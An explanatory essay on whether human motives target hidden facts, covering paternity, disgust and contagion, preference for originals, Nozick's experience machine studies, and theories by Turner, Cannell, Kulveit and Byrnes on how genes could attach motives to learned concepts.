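If men have an evolved motive aimed at biological fatherhood, news about paternity should affect them more than it affects women. They should also be less devoted to other men's children in every culture, even when nobody is watching. The private bias among the Himba fits these predictions, as does the withdrawal of fathers in Albuquerque who doubted their paternity. Males of many other species similarly reduce their care when they have lost paternity. In the laboratory story, however, men did not react more strongly than women to a baby without their genes. This counts against such a motive, though it would count more if the story had included a rival. Anyone who proposes such a motive also has to explain how genes could connect it to an idea that every man has to learn.

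A cultural rule would lead men to treat children as their society requires, most reliably when others can see them do it. Himba gifts and brideprice fit this explanation best. A rule can also explain why biology matters so much in countries where the law ties a man's duties to it. It is harder to explain this way why some men would break the law to test in secret, or why people are upset by a mistake in an imaginary world without ordinary families. But people absorb rules and apply them in private. Chris's first reaction, for example, was to enforce a rule he had set for himself.

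The remaining possibility is that people become attached to whatever they regard as their own, and learn from those around them what makes a child theirs. If so, men would mind losing a genetic link no more than women do, as in the laboratory story. Their concern would also depend on local beliefs about parenthood, including mistaken ones. In many South American societies, people believe that one child can have several biological fathers. Scelza and colleagues report that among the Barí and the Aché, children with more than one named father are more likely to survive. Each man may be helping a child he considers partly his, although he might also be helping for the mother's sake.

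On this account, raising a child can also make it one's own, which would explain why some men still feel like fathers after a negative paternity test. It would also cover stepfathers. Anderson, Kaplan and Lancaster (1999) note that men do care for children their partners had with other men, though they may do so partly to please the partner. But the idea is weak because it can fit almost any result. It allows genes, a name or years of care to make a child one's own, but doesn't yet predict which will prevail when they conflict.

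Attachment to one's own still fits the evidence best, and culture supplies much of what counts as "own". A specifically male motive is possible but has little direct support. In either case, the wish for a biological child passes the news test, because it responds to a belief that any relevant evidence can change. A man's love for a child he has already raised often survives the news that the child is not biologically his, so it seems to be aimed at the child rather than at paternity. The relative strength of these two motives may explain much of why some men leave and others stay.

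It is less certain whether a man who wants a biological child wants the child to be his or only wants to feel sure that it is. Suppose a prospective father must choose between two fertility clinics that hide their mistakes. One uses the wrong sperm in one case in 100, while the other does so in one case in 1,000 but charges more. Whichever he chooses, he will forget these figures and feel equally sure that the child is his. If he only wants to feel sure, he has no reason to pay the higher price.

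## Caring about an object's history and whether an experience is real

People care about hidden facts that matter a great deal for natural selection, such as whether a man is a child's biological father, but they also care about some that seem to matter far less. They would rather not drink juice that has touched a sterilised cockroach, even if it tastes like any other juice. Children want their own teddy bear back and not a perfect copy, and most people say they would refuse a lifelong illusion of a wonderful life. In each case, people know the thing they reject would seem just as good to them, or better, so their preference must depend on what they believe about it.

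### Food that has touched something disgusting

Anthropologists described two "laws" of magic in traditional societies. Under the law of contagion, things that have touched continue to influence each other. Under the law of similarity, things that look alike share deeper properties. *Operation of the Laws of Sympathetic Magic in Disgust and Other Domains* (Rozin, Millman and Nemeroff, 1986) showed that both laws fit the behaviour of Americans. People found a drink less desirable after a dead, sterilised cockroach had briefly touched it. They liked a laundered shirt less if someone they disliked had worn it, and they rejected fudge shaped like dog faeces.

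*Head versus heart* lists similar cases, such as reluctance to drink apple juice from a brand new bedpan, or to wear a sweater that was worn by someone with AIDS and then sterilised by heat. Participants often laugh at themselves or almost apologise, because they can see that their reluctance is irrational. This reluctance may not be peculiar to Americans. *A cognitive account of manipulative sympathetic magic* reports that the phrase "sympathetic magic" appears in records for 125 of the 359 cultures in a large ethnographic database, though a keyword search counts anthropologists' use of the phrase rather than people's beliefs.

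Disgust can pass the news test, as when someone refuses a drink after hearing what has been in the glass. Haidt (1997) argues in *Body psyche and culture* that disgust depends less on how a thing tastes or smells than on ideas about what it is and where it has been.

According to an influential proposal, disgust evolved to protect people from infection. Bacteria and viruses are invisible and many spread by contact, so a person who avoids only food that looks or smells bad will sometimes eat something dangerous. Remembering what the food has touched gives better protection. Taste-aversion learning can't protect as well, because it starts only after the animal has fallen ill, and the first infection may be fatal. On this proposal, disgust looks like concern about a hidden state.

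But if disgust were aimed at infection, a guarantee that there were no germs should remove it. The sterilised cockroach is an imperfect test of this, since people may not fully trust the sterilisation. The bedpan and the fudge are better counterfeit tests of the aversion. Nobody has ever used the bedpan, so the juice has no bad history, and everyone knows that the fudge is fudge. A person who wanted only to avoid infection would therefore eat the fudge.

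Beliefs therefore seem to start disgust more easily than they stop it. Selection could have produced this imbalance. Suppose that one in 200 drinks with a suspicious history carries a disease, and that catching the disease is as bad as going without 1,000 drinks. Accepting a suspicious drink is then, on average, as bad as going without 1,000/200 = 5 drinks, while refusing it means going without one. Reassurance would have to cut the risk to a fifth before drinking was as good as refusing. Few people in the past could have offered reassurance that reliable, so a tendency to discount it would have done little harm.

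That doesn't explain the fudge, which carries no risk to discount. More likely, the sight of something that looks like faeces triggers disgust directly, whatever the person knows. Disgust appears to respond both to an estimate of contamination, which draws on learned beliefs about an object's history, and to some cues that no belief can override. People can separately want to avoid disease, which leads them to refuse clear water after a cholera warning but drink it once it has been boiled. A person who laughs at their own reluctance to drink the juice probably has both motives, and reassurance satisfies only the desire to avoid disease.

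### Originals and copies

In *Children prefer certain individuals over perfect duplicates* (2008), the psychologists Bruce Hood and Paul Bloom showed young children a machine that appeared to copy objects, then let them choose between an original and its apparent duplicate. Children who had brought an attachment object, which they took to bed every night, were less willing to accept a replacement than children who had brought a favourite toy. According to the University of Bristol's *Why children love their security blankets*, a quarter of the children refused to let the machine copy their special object, and most of those who agreed wanted the original back.

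A child might worry that the copy would smell wrong or feel different, and these qualities matter most in an attachment object. A second experiment mostly avoids this problem because the children had no history with the object. Hood and Bloom put a metal goblet in the machine and told children that it had belonged to Queen Elizabeth II. The children often valued it more than the copy. They didn't show this preference for another kind of valuable object, so they were not simply assuming that originals are always better. They could still have been repeating what they had heard adults say about royal possessions.

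Children also seem to think that copying has limits. In *Do children think that duplicating the body also duplicates the mind?*, a machine appeared to duplicate a live hamster in front of five- and six-year-olds. The children thought that the second hamster shared more of the first one's physical features than of its memories. Naming the original made them even less likely to think that the duplicate shared its memories. Many children think of a teddy bear as a particular individual, so it makes sense for them to doubt that a machine could duplicate it.

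An object's history also affects whether adults want to buy it. In *Celebrity contagion and the value of objects* (2011), George Newman, Gil Diesendruck and Paul Bloom asked people about buying things that had belonged to celebrities, and varied how much physical contact the owner had had with them. They found that this contact strongly affected willingness to buy, especially among people more sensitive to contagion. Measures of contagion explained most of the value people placed on the objects.

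Smithsonian Magazine's *Science Explores Our Magical Belief in the Power of Celebrity* describes a similar pattern that Newman and Bloom later found in real auctions. Objects that seemed to have had more contact with their owners generally sold for more, relative to the auction house's estimate. The possessions of the investment fraudster Bernie Madoff sold for slightly less if they seemed to have had more contact with him. Contact made no difference to the prices of objects that sold for more than $10,000, but most of these were jewellery, whose value may depend mainly on the stones. Some bidders may also have been thinking about resale, though a high resale price requires somebody to want the object for its history.

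Fear of infection cannot explain these prices, because a sweater worn often should carry more germs than one left in a drawer, whoever the owner was. But whether contact raises or lowers the price seems to depend on how people feel about the owner.

A preference for originals passes both the news test and the counterfeit test. A collector loses interest in a film star's sweater after learning that it is an identical replica, and a child who believes a machine has copied their teddy bear still asks for the original. Both want an object with a particular history, which a copy can't have. This is better evidence for a motive that targets a hidden fact than the disgust experiments are, because people lose the attraction when they learn that the object isn't the original, but often stay disgusted after learning that there are no germs.

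### Nozick's experience machine

Nozick introduced his experience machine in 1974 and returned to it in 1989. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* quotes the later version, in which the machine gives users any experiences they want, such as writing a great poem or being in love. Users enter for life and forget entering. Everyone else can have a machine too, so nobody has to stay outside to look after others, and the beings who provide the machines are friendly and trustworthy.

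If people wanted nothing except experiences, they would have no reason to refuse Nozick's experience machine. Nozick thought that most people would refuse it, and concluded that they want something more, including contact with reality. Philosophers have mainly used the example against hedonism, the theory that only pleasure and pain determine how well a person's life goes for them. That argument also has to move from what people want to what is good for them. The usual defence of this step is that so many people want contact with reality because it really is good for them. We don't need the step if we are asking only what motives are aimed at.

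The machine also separates wanting something to be true from wanting to believe it. Inside, users would be sure that their friends were real and that they had written the poem themselves. Someone who wanted only that certainty could get it from the machine, just as the pill would satisfy a mother who wanted only to feel certain that her child was safe. Refusing the machine therefore suggests that the person cares whether the belief is true.

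Most people say they would refuse to enter Nozick's experience machine. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), Dan Weijers gave 79 students Nozick's 1974 version of the scenario, and 66 (84%) preferred reality. In PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 77% of 1,642 philosophers said they would not enter and 13% said they would, though many of them would have known the standard answer.

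Weijers judged that 34% of the students who preferred reality had rejected part of the scenario, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Even without those 22 students, most preferred reality (44 of the remaining 57, or 77%).

Others said they had responsibilities to other people. In the debate about hedonism, this answer counts as another failure to follow the instructions, because the question is meant to be about the person's own good. But it is useful evidence about motives, because a parent who refuses the machine for the sake of real children wants something for those children that no experience of caring for them would provide.

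### Reversing the choice

People may refuse the machine simply because of *status quo bias*, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. In 1994 Adam Kolber proposed separating this bias from a preference for reality by asking people to imagine that they are already in a machine and can leave. A preference for reality should then lead them to leave, while status quo bias should lead them to stay.

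Felipe De Brigard tested this on undergraduates in a 2010 study, with 24 people answering each version. In the story, as the Chronicle of Higher Education describes it, a stranger comes to the door and explains that there has been a mistake and the student's whole life has been a computer program. Some students were told nothing about their real life. Others were told that they were really in a maximum-security prison, or that they were a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

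Weijers tried to remove the bias altogether by having his students advise a stranger called Boris, who had spent half his life in a machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Boris had to choose one for good, and the machine had given him nearly all of his most enjoyable experiences. Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, changed the story so that Boris would be equally happy either way. Weijers (2018), in *Experience Machine Experiments*, also offered a machine to people recruited online, and told one group that their family and friends had all moved into machines of their own.

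| Scenario | Preferred reality |
|---|---|
| Nozick's machine (Weijers) | 84% |
| Already in a machine, real life not described (De Brigard) | 54% |
| Already in a machine, really a millionaire (De Brigard) | 50% |
| Already in a machine, really in prison (De Brigard) | 13% |
| Advice to Boris, machine more enjoyable (Weijers) | 45% |
| Advice to Boris, equally happy either way (Rowland) | 90% |
| Machine offered in 2018 (Weijers) | 58% |
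| The same, family and friends already in machines (Weijers) | 32% |

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives 13% as De Brigard's result for reversing the choice, but that figure comes from the prison version, and people have good reasons to avoid prison that are unrelated to the status quo. The version with no description is a fairer comparison. If De Brigard's students were like Weijers's, and the two stories differed only in where people started, then about 54% would choose reality wherever they started, 16% would choose the machine wherever they started, and status quo bias would keep the other 30% where they were.

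This is only a rough estimate. With 24 people in a group, the 54% could easily be wrong by 20 percentage points in either direction. The stories also differed in other ways. Nozick's machine offers the best experiences imaginable, while De Brigard's had supplied only the life the student already knew. When De Brigard added that life outside would be nothing like the student's life so far, 59% chose to stay in the machine. The philosopher Basil Smith pointed out in 2011 that leaving would also have meant losing everyone the student knew.

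Weijers's own experiments suggest that the status quo is only part of the explanation. The share choosing the machine rose by about 40 percentage points between Nozick's story and the one about Boris. Rewriting the story to prevent misunderstandings added 16 points, having people choose for a stranger instead of themselves added 12, and splitting the stranger's past between the machine and reality added the last 12. The increase from choosing for a stranger need not come from removing a bias. *The experience machine and the expertise defense* also reports that some people who refuse the machine for themselves would advise a stranger to enter. They may refuse because of their own friends and plans, which a stranger doesn't share.

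Rowland points out that a person can value reality and still advise Boris to take the machine, if the machine is enjoyable enough. When both options offered equal happiness, 73 of 81 people chose reality. They could not answer that it made no difference, but only one of the 73 gave an explanation suggesting that they would have. The remaining objection is that choosing reality meant giving up no happiness, so anyone who suspected even slightly that reality matters should have chosen it. Rowland's result shows that most people give reality some weight, but not how much they would give up for it. Nozick's version is better evidence on that, because the people who refuse are turning down a great deal of pleasure.

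In the 2018 experiment, 58% of 140 people turned down a machine that offered convincing, improved versions of everyone the user loved. When family and friends had already gone into machines, only 32% of 101 people turned it down. Weijers takes this to mean that reality is much less attractive without existing relationships. People may want the company of their actual friends, which had become impossible in either world. But staying outside alone would also be less pleasant than staying with friends, so someone who cared only about pleasure would be more likely to enter a machine too. The first group's refusals are harder to explain by pleasure.

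People were also more willing to accept a pill than a machine. In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, described in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 29% accepted an experience machine, while 53% accepted a pill that would improve their experiences. The pill changes how people feel without giving them false beliefs about their surroundings, so people who object to the machine because it would cut them off from the world have less reason to object to the pill. A pill is also more familiar than a tank full of electrodes, which could explain part of the difference.

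A defender of hedonism can still say that people refuse the machine because the thought of entering it upsets them now. Matthew Silverstein argued in 2000 that even a preference for reality comes from the desire for pleasure, because pleasure shapes which desires people form. That may be how the preference develops, but the preference could still be for reality itself. A child may learn to value honesty because lies had painful consequences, and later object to a lie that will never hurt anyone.

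All of these answers are about imaginary choices, so people gave up nothing by saying no to a machine. Real choices about facts that people will never learn would be stronger evidence. *Red or Blue Pill?*, a registered plan for an economics experiment, addresses such choices with the example of a taxpayer who can never find out whether the money went to a good cause or a bad one.

### Counterfeits that people accept

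People often knowingly accept substitutes. They drink artificially sweetened cola, become aroused by images of people who aren't there, and cry over fictional characters. Church Life Journal's *The Experience Machine Thought Experiment Expanded* treats video games as a mild, everyday experience machine. De Brigard's *Reality Doesn't Matter* (2025) gives the example of Second Life, an online virtual world where users find meaning and fulfilment.

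A virtual experience can be almost as good as the original. *Aesthetic experience in the physical and immersive virtual space* (Tomasetig, Maravita and colleagues, 2026) compared visits to an exhibition with visits to a virtual reality copy of it. The two groups had comparable aesthetic experiences, and a year later they gave similar ratings for how vivid their memories were and how willing they would be to go again.

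These cases show that some motives need only the cues. Pornography is the clearest example, because it can satisfy sexual desire in someone who knows no partner is present. Sexual arousal therefore seems to target certain sights and sounds, or at least to be satisfied by them. But the same person may also want a partner who loves them, and would be hurt to discover that a partner had been pretending.

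A reader can be deeply moved by a novel about a childhood in poverty without minding that the author invented it. If the same book had been sold as a memoir, the reader might feel cheated on learning that it was invented, although every word is the same. A story can make readers sad or keep them in suspense even when they know it is invented, but their interest in what really happened to someone ends when they learn that it never happened.

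Someone who plays a video game every evening can refuse Nozick's experience machine without contradiction. The game satisfies a wish for excitement or challenge and leaves the player's friends, children and work in place, whereas the machine would replace them with simulations. Enjoying the game shows that a simulation can satisfy the wish for excitement, but it is little evidence about whether one could satisfy the player's other wishes.

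### Evolved motives and by-products

Disgust is the strongest candidate for a product of selection. Contact with faeces or a corpse would have been dangerous throughout human history, so avoiding food that had touched them would have been useful. The rejection of fudge that looks like faeces is more likely a by-product of the same system, since such false alarms would rarely have done much harm.

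Our ancestors had good reason to keep track of individuals. A mother needed to stay with her own baby and not settle for a similar one, and anyone with a reliable ally needed to remember which person it was. If people evolved to form attachments to individuals, a child who understands that a perfect copy of her teddy bear is a different object will refuse it without any special motive about copies. The attachment can't have evolved to help children refuse perfect copies, because our ancestors never encountered any. People could value a celebrity's sweater because they admire the celebrity and tend to think that contact transfers qualities. Owning something that showed a connection to a powerful person might also have been a real advantage, and the auction prices can't rule this out.

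Selection could not have favoured refusing a lifelong illusion either, since nobody had ever been offered one, but it could have favoured caring about ordinary deceptions. The philosopher Shelly Kagan imagined a businessman who dies happy, believing that his family loves him and his colleagues respect him, when all of them were pretending for their own gain. Most people think his life went worse than that of a man who really had the love and respect. In real life such deceptions often come to light, and a false friend may leave when help is most needed. Wanting real loyalty gives people a reason to look for signs of pretence, which they would have a reason to avoid if they wanted only to feel loved.

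The preference for reality may come from people's other goals rather than being a separate motive. A person who wants particular friends to be happy, and who understands that the machine contains only imitations of them, already has a reason to stay out. The 2018 results fit this account, since most people chose the machine once their friends and family were out of reach. The 32% who still refused may have had other goals they could meet only in the real world, such as doing work that helps strangers, or they may have been reluctant to change.

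## How genes could attach a motive to a learned concept

A person who refuses the experience machine for the sake of their friends cares about particular people, and a man who wants a biological child has a motive that depends on a concept he had to learn. Genes can't encode either motive directly, because DNA doesn't describe anyone's friends and newborns have no concept of fatherhood. Yet most people come to care about their friends and children, so something about how genes build brains must make this likely.

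### Why genes can't simply point to a concept

In 2022 the AI researcher Alex Turner argued that genes have almost no direct way to attach a motive to a learned concept. He started from a problem in AI. Suppose engineers want a system to value trees. After training, it may have much the same concept of a tree as a person. But the engineers can't write a program beforehand to find that concept inside the system, because they don't know which connections will encode it.

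Turner thinks genes face the same difficulty. The cortex, the outer part of the brain where most complex thought happens, probably starts with more or less random connections and learns its concepts from experience. Even the general area that handles language varies from person to person. The neurons that come to encode "death" probably differ between brains, so no gene can specify a circuit that connects to them and produces fear.

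The senses are different because the nerve cells that carry signals from the eye are in a predictable place. Genes could build a circuit that takes input from those cells and triggers reward when it detects a simple pattern, such as a cute face. Turner has no objection to such circuits, but he doubts that genes can build one that detects when a person is thinking about their family, about cheating on their partner, about someone who may be swindling them, or about the difference between reality and fiction. He concludes that if most people have strong feelings about these things, the feelings must come from simpler inborn machinery, such as reward circuits and general rules for learning, combined with experience.

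Concepts might still form in predictable places, since people have similar experiences. The visual cortex reliably learns to detect edges in one area, and the concept of a person might form at a fixed position relative to that area. Turner answers that people born blind use their brains very differently, so a circuit wired to the usual place would miss the concept, yet blind people care about others as sighted people do. This is a good argument against finding the concept by its position, but it doesn't rule out finding it in other ways.

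Genes might pick out a learned concept by the situations in which it is active. To find the concept of death, for example, a circuit could strengthen its connections to neurons that respond to whatever follows serious illness, resembles dreamless sleep and leaves other people unable to act. Turner finds this implausible, partly because illness and sleep are learned concepts too, so the circuit would have to find those first. A fear of death may not need a special circuit, because anyone who has plans, or children to look after, has a reason to avoid dying once they understand what it is.

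Turner sets out three possibilities, at least one of which must be true:

- Genes overcame the problem in a way that people could copy when they build AI.
- Genes overcame it in a way that people can't copy.
- Genes can't refer directly to most of the concepts that matter to people.

He believes the last and finds it encouraging, because people usually end up caring about their families anyway, so some indirect method must work.

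Turner at first gave a chance of under 4% that evolution had produced a circuit for detecting thoughts about other people. After talking to another AI researcher, Richard Ngo, he gave about an 8% chance that genes have access to several interesting mental events. He later lowered this to 3%, citing Daniel Lehrman's argument from the 1950s about pecking in chicks. Konrad Lorenz had treated pecking as innate, but Lehrman pointed to research that traced it to movements the embryo makes inside the egg. This seems a weak reason to lower the estimate, because genes may have helped to arrange that development.

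A genetic study could provide better evidence. If a gene variant changed how its carriers felt about seeking power and had no other effect, genes would have precise, though possibly indirect, control over that motive. It would be hard to show that the variant had no other effect.

### A crude detector that trains a better one

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, replied to Turner that evolution has overcome this problem many times. In what he calls *proxy matching*, an inborn circuit responds to a crude sign of the target. This circuit only needs to be accurate early in life, when few other things trigger it. Its responses train a second circuit, which can learn to identify the target far more accurately and gradually takes over.

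In *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes uses imprinting, in which a young bird learns whom to follow, as his main example. He writes that a gosling imprints on a conspicuous object that it sees between about 13 and 16 hours after hatching. The object is almost always its mother, but goslings separated from their mothers have imprinted on other animals, and even on boots and boxes.

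Experiments on domestic chicks have separated the inborn preference from what the chick learns. In the 1980s Gabriel Horn, Mark Johnson and their colleagues found that chicks raised in the dark tended to approach a stuffed hen rather than a box. A stuffed hen with its parts rearranged was just as attractive if the head and neck were intact. In 2005 Giorgio Vallortigara and colleagues found that newly hatched chicks preferred points of light that moved like a walking animal, but a cat's walk attracted them as much as a hen's. Horn's group also found that damage to one region of the forebrain stopped chicks from learning to prefer a particular object but did not remove their preference for hen-like objects.

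The inborn part therefore responds to something like "has a head and neck" or "moves like an animal". The chick then learns what one individual looks like, which no gene could have specified. Byrnes suggests how the two might fit together in a gosling. During the sensitive period, a simple visual system in the midbrain detects something roughly like a mother and sends a training signal to neurons that also receive input from the learned visual system. Those neurons learn to respond to whatever the gosling is looking at. When the period ends, the training signal stops for good, so their learned response stays fixed. Their output goes to inborn circuits that reward the gosling for staying close. Byrnes says he has not read the research on imprinting deeply enough to know whether this is right.

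Imprinting goes wrong when the first suitable object is not the mother. A warbler that learns what its chicks look like from its first brood runs the same risk. Imprinting replaces a crude cue with a much more specific one, but it does not give the gosling a motive aimed at motherhood. A gosling that has imprinted on a boot seems to want the boot, and nothing suggests that it would leave if it could learn that the boot was not its mother.

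Cannell thinks similar processes could reach more abstract targets in stages. Jealousy might begin with inborn circuits for sexual attraction, which fix a person's attention on someone. Other circuits respond to signs of interest, such as gazes, smiles or laughter. When the person sees the one they want exchanging those signs with somebody else, the two responses together could pick out the learned idea "the person I want is attracted to another". Cannell also suggests that the brain could estimate kinship from how much of its capacity it devotes to modelling someone, since people usually know their relatives best.

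Turner replied that imprinting doesn't meet his challenge, because a mother's appearance reaches the senses directly. He couldn't think of a crude sign that would reliably lead a brain to the concept of being cheated. Cannell accepts that the process is reliable only if early life is fairly normal, and counts its failures as evidence for it, such as when people become aroused by images or angry at inanimate objects. A crude detector would produce these errors, but they would also occur if the motives had never attached to a concept.

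### Goals that genes set through the body

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, based his reply to Turner on the fact that genes were controlling bodies long before any animal had a cortex. A single cell reliably grows into an elephant, and organisms without any nervous system find food, avoid danger and reproduce. By the time more complex brains evolved, genes could already specify complicated goals chemically.

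According to Kulveit, the newer parts of the brain receive the state of these older systems through *interoception*, the sense of the body's condition. Genes set the desired level of some bodily signals, such as hunger, and the brain learns what brings the signals to that level. Someone who thinks about a dangerous-looking person with a weapon feels an evolutionarily old bodily alarm. The brain has learned to predict that alarm and plans to avoid whatever leads to it. Because the brain links the concept "weapon" to the alarm as it learns to predict the body's state, genes don't need to locate the concept.

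Turner agreed that he should have discussed these older systems, but asked what evidence shows that they give genes access to abstract ideas. He also couldn't see how bodily signals would make love of family easier to specify. Kulveit's account fits the salt-hungry rats, whose hormones change the value of a remembered taste, but it fits paternity much less well, because nothing in a father's body detects whether a child is his.

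If genes set a goal as a level of some bodily signal, anything that produces that level would seem to satisfy the goal. A frightened person would then want safety only as a way to feel calm. Kulveit's account explains how a thought could come to matter to an animal, but it doesn't by itself explain why a mother would refuse a pill that made her wrongly certain her child was safe.

### Predictors that read the world model

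Byrnes's *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2026) gives the most detailed proposal. It divides the brain into a *learning subsystem*, which includes the cortex, striatum and amygdala, and a *steering subsystem*, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, with circuits specified by genes. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) quotes Byrnes's claim that all human motivations come ultimately from "relatively simple, genetically hardcoded circuits" in the steering subsystem. These circuits can't interpret anything a person has learned. Yet hearing that one acquaintance finds you attractive feels different from hearing the same about another, even though the two thoughts involve much the same kinds of brain activity.

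Byrnes starts with inborn detectors like the ones in Turner's argument. The brainstem has its own simple visual system, which might respond to anything that moves like a spider. It would react to some harmless creatures and miss a venomous spider that sits still. Other detectors respond to human faces, voices and touch.

The learning subsystem also contains what Byrnes calls short-term predictors. Each is a small group of neurons that learns to predict one inborn reaction, such as alarm at a spider. Its inputs come from all over the learned world model, and it strengthens those that help it predict the reaction, so they can represent concepts that no ancestor had. The output, however, always goes to the same inborn circuit, so genes can build that connection before the brain has learned anything. The prediction can also trigger the reaction by itself, which is why a person may shudder on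 hearing that a spider is behind them.

Explaining compassion requires more than this, because the steering subsystem has to receive information about someone else's feelings. Byrnes proposes that some predictors learn only while a person is attending to their own bodily feelings. One of these might learn which concepts in the world model go with the person's own pleasure. Later the person sees a friend, Zoe, smiling. Seeing a face triggers what Byrnes calls the *social attention reflex*, which shifts attention from the person's own body to Zoe for a fraction of a second. What the person knows about Zoe can then activate the concept of pleasure. The predictor responds as usual, but a circuit in the steering subsystem treats the response as information about Zoe because the reflex is active.

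Another inborn circuit could then turn Zoe's apparent pleasure into reward if she is a friend, or into displeasure if she is an enemy. Byrnes thinks the same circuit also makes people want others to like them. It is most active when someone makes eye contact or tries to get our attention, and at those moments the other person is usually thinking about us.

*Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models* argues that compassion arises by default, without such special arrangements. On this view, a brain that has learned to value its own happiness will also give some value to another person's happiness, because the two ideas are similar, and evolution has often had to limit this effect, for example towards rivals. Byrnes replies in *Against empathy-by-default* that brains easily learn to have different feelings about similar situations. If watching someone else eat chocolate leads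 you to expect a pleasure that never comes, ordinary learning should remove the expectation. Since adults still feel for other people, something must prevent this learning or make up for it.

### How a motive moves from a cue to a concept

Simple arithmetic shows how a predictor could carry a motive from a cue to a concept. Suppose that a predictor for alarm gives each concept a weight, starting at zero, and that "spider" is the only relevant concept active. Its prediction is then the weight of "spider", which changes after each event by the rule

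new weight = old weight + *α* × (*R* − *P*).

Here *P* is the prediction, *R* is 1 if the inborn detector sets off alarm and 0 if it does not, and *α* is the learning rate, say 0.5. Over three encounters with a spider, the weight rises to 0.5, 0.75 and then 0.875. If somebody then mentions a spider under the bed, the concept becomes active and the predictor produces strong alarm, even though nothing has triggered the detector.

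In real life, many concepts are active at once. One reader asked Byrnes why a person who finds a spider on an old exercise bike doesn't become afraid of exercise bikes. Byrnes answered that attention jumps to the spider, so "spider" gains most of the weight. He accepted that "exercise bike" would gain some too, but probably too little to notice, and that it would lose this weight after the person encountered a few more bikes without spiders.

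The rule removes a fear in the same way. If the person hears about a spider three more times and the detector never fires, the weight falls from 0.875 to about 0.11. That is reasonable for a fear of spiders in a house that has none, but the rule would work badly for love. A mother whose daughter had moved abroad would often think about her without seeing her face or hearing her voice, and each thought would weaken the motive.

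In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025), Byrnes suggests that brains might avoid this if the predictor for the presence of other people learns only when the inborn detectors are responding to someone. At other times its learning rate, *α*, is zero, so in the calculation the weight stays at 0.875 however often the detector fails to respond. The predictor therefore continues to respond to thoughts about absent people.

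Byrnes gives the example of a supernatural being that offers your spouse a small bubble tea if you let it vaporise a planet of happy, peaceful aliens. Nobody will ever know, and the planet is too far away for any signal from it to reach Earth. Byrnes expects people to refuse, even if the aliens have no faces and communicate by gurgling. Nothing about the aliens would ever have triggered an inborn detector, but the idea of their suffering overlaps with the idea of human suffering, to which compassion already responds.

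This would help explain how people can care about facts that never affect their experience, such as a granddaughter's happiness after their death. Although selection could not have tuned a motive to those facts, it could have favoured predictors that learn from people who are present. The world model would then extend the motive to absent people.

### What could keep a motive attached to the fact

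Pausing learning stops the motive from fading, but the motive still responds to a thought rather than to the fact itself. A mother might therefore be content to think her child was safe, whether or not that was true.

One obstacle is that people can't believe whatever they like. In discussions of *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes points out that the world model learns by predicting sensory input, not simply by adopting the beliefs that would feel best. Someone who knows that a friend is unhappy generally can't decide to think otherwise, though they can try to persuade themselves and sometimes succeed.

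The way people plan may matter more. Suppose the mother is considering the pill that would leave her certain her child was safe. To judge that plan, she has to imagine it using her current beliefs, so she pictures herself calm while her child is still in danger. This picture is awful to her if her motive has attached to the concept "my child is safe", even though the pill would calm her, but attractive if it has attached to "I feel relieved". So a motive that works entirely through thoughts can still favour changing the world over changing the thoughts, if it has attached to a concept about the world.

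A person with such a motive also has reasons to protect it. Byrnes says he avoids cigarettes because he doesn't want to become addicted to them. He also imagines a man who has long campaigned to prevent nuclear war and turns down a drug that would make him content with the world as it is. The man would enjoy the contentment, but he foresees that he would stop working for disarmament.

These protections often fail. People burn out in jobs with traumatised clients, or see less of a friend who is always miserable. Byrnes thinks a reward for pleasant thoughts about others should produce exactly this, and that the puzzle is why people ever attend to a suffering friend. So a person may want a friend to be well but also want to avoid thinking about whether they are. Some of the men who would rather not take a paternity test may have a similar conflict.

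Pausing the learning also has a drawback. The motive then depends heavily on which experiences came first, and those experiences may not determine how it should apply to new cases. Suppose a predictor has learned from ordinary families, where nearly all the children a parent raises are biologically theirs. "The child I raised" and "the child with my genes" would have predicted the inborn reactions equally well. That training doesn't determine which one a father will care about when a DNA test shows that a child he raised isn't biologically his. This fits the variety of men's reactions, though culture and anger at a partner could also explain it.

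Byrnes's account rules out an inborn circuit that responds to biological fatherhood itself. He argues that social instincts can respond directly only to what another person seems to be feeling, because the steering subsystem can't interpret anything else in that person's mind. It can't respond directly to the thought "this child carries my genes", just as it can't respond directly to the fact that someone is looking at a saxophone. If he is right, the idea of having a biological child must have become desirable through other feelings, such as affection or pride in what others admire.

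### What neuroscience has established

Byrnes considers his account of the division of the brain, the inborn detectors and the basic predictors "rock-solid". He feels "pretty good" about his account of the control of attention and learning, but calls the specific circuits for compassion and for wanting to be liked "much more new and speculative". In May 2026 he rewrote much of his explanation of how the brain represents other people's feelings, partly to correct errors.

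An essay in Asterisk that is sympathetic to the theory calls it "far from validated in its details", but cites good evidence that the hypothalamus and brainstem contain much specialised machinery. A 2023 study led by Fei Chen found that a disproportionate share of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. Catherine Dulac's laboratory has identified circuits in the mouse hypothalamus that make isolation unpleasant and increase social contact afterwards, and David Anderson's has found others that control mating. These findings show that genes build circuits for social motives, but not that those circuits respond to abstract concepts.

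There is also evidence that an inborn signal can attach to something the brain has learned. When sickness made mice avoid grape Kool-Aid, genes did not have to specify in advance which neurons would represent the flavour. Fruit flies have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, which send signals to different compartments of the region where the fly learns associations. This arrangement resembles a set of separate predictors, each with its own training signal, but the fly's associations are mostly simple.

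Songbirds provide a better example of reward that depends on learned content. A young bird memorises the song of an older tutor, then practises it thousands of times. Its dopamine neurons signal whether each note came out closer to the memorised song or further from it. When the bird sings to a potential mate, the same circuits suppress these signals. The reward therefore depends on the social situation and on a comparison with a memory that genes could not have contained. But the memory is of a sound, which is much closer to the senses than a concept like "my friend is unhappy".

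How far this extends to people is still conjecture. Nobody has found a human predictor that responds to "my child" or "my friend", or shown that its learning pauses when no one is present. It is also uncertain how much of the cortex's organisation is there from the start. Byrnes admits that one possible answer to the puzzle is that the cortex doesn't learn its concepts from scratch. Genes do influence which regions handle sight and which sound, but that influence is far too coarse to distinguish one acquaintance from another.

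Byrnes suggests tracing the signals from a brainstem detector that responds to faces. If the social attention reflex exists, some of those signals should reach the group of cells that triggers it. Researchers could then test whether thoughts of an absent companion activate the same cells.

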